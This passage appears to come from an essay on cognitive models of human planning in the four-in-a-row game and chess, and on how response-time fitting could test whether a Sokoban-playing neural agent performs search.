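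The model also helps explain why players improve. Over five sessions, 30 people gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while players' scoring of positions got slightly worse. The players also moved faster in later sessions, so they planned further ahead in less time. Deeper planning therefore doesn't have to come from longer thinking, just as a better-trained Hex agent needs less search to play equally well.

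Every estimate depends on the model, and van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that people may notice patterns it leaves out, though their main results held up under several alternative versions. The model also gives a planning depth of four to six moves, which is more than players report. The researchers suggest this is partly because the model plans its later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice is effectively settled.

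Different models may also fit different players. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a version of this model that searches about five moves deep with a simpler one that differs in how far it looks ahead and how it scores positions. The paper describes people who are new to a game as using quick, shallow simulation. Both models involve trying out moves, so the disagreement is only about how much people search.

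A good fit also doesn't rule out a better model. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* trained neural networks to estimate how well any model could predict people's choices in the four-in-a-row game. If a network without built-in search can predict those choices, predicting them isn't enough to show that people search. Much of the evidence for search has to come from response times and eye movements.

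Response times also need careful interpretation. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) relates how long players think to how much further thought is worth in the position. A player may therefore move quickly despite having many alternatives, if thinking about them wouldn't change much. A search model without a sensible stopping rule would wrongly predict a long pause there.

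The same method could work for the Sokoban agent, whose pacing is a kind of response time. Researchers could fit two models to its moves, one that searches and one that improves a single route, and then compare how well each predicts where the agent paces and for how long. If the search model predicted the pauses well and did better than the other model, that would be much stronger evidence of search than the 4.7% gain. But a network trained to imitate a searching agent closely enough might copy both its moves and its pauses, and this test would not distinguish it from that agent.
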